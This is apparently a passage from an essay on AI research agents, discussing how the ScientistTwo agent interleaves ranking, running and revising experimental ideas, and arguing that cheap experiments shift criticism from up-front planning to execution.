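Some systems mix planning and execution so closely that calling planning a separate stage seems artificial. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes an agent that runs its top-ranked ideas and revises them based on the results. Revision alone could leave the search stuck near its first ideas, so each round the agent also adds some untested original ideas, starting with the most novel. It stops when it has enough successes or reaches the maximum number of rounds.

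Many of the proposals in such a loop depend on earlier results, so an agent that wrote and ranked all its proposals at the start would never consider them. This is a good objection to planning everything in advance, and the gains from execution-guided search support it.

But an agent in the loop still has to decide what to run next. ScientistTwo ranks its ideas before the first round and chooses which untested ones to add in each later round. The cost rule applies to each of these choices, with values of $p$, $a$ and $b$ that change as results come in. The agent also has to set its decision criteria before each run.

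How much planning is separate from experimenting therefore depends on how many rounds of experiments the agent can run. If an experiment takes five minutes, the agent can start from a rough idea and use the results to correct it. But it may get only one attempt at a three-month project or a clinical trial, so almost all of the useful criticism has to come first.
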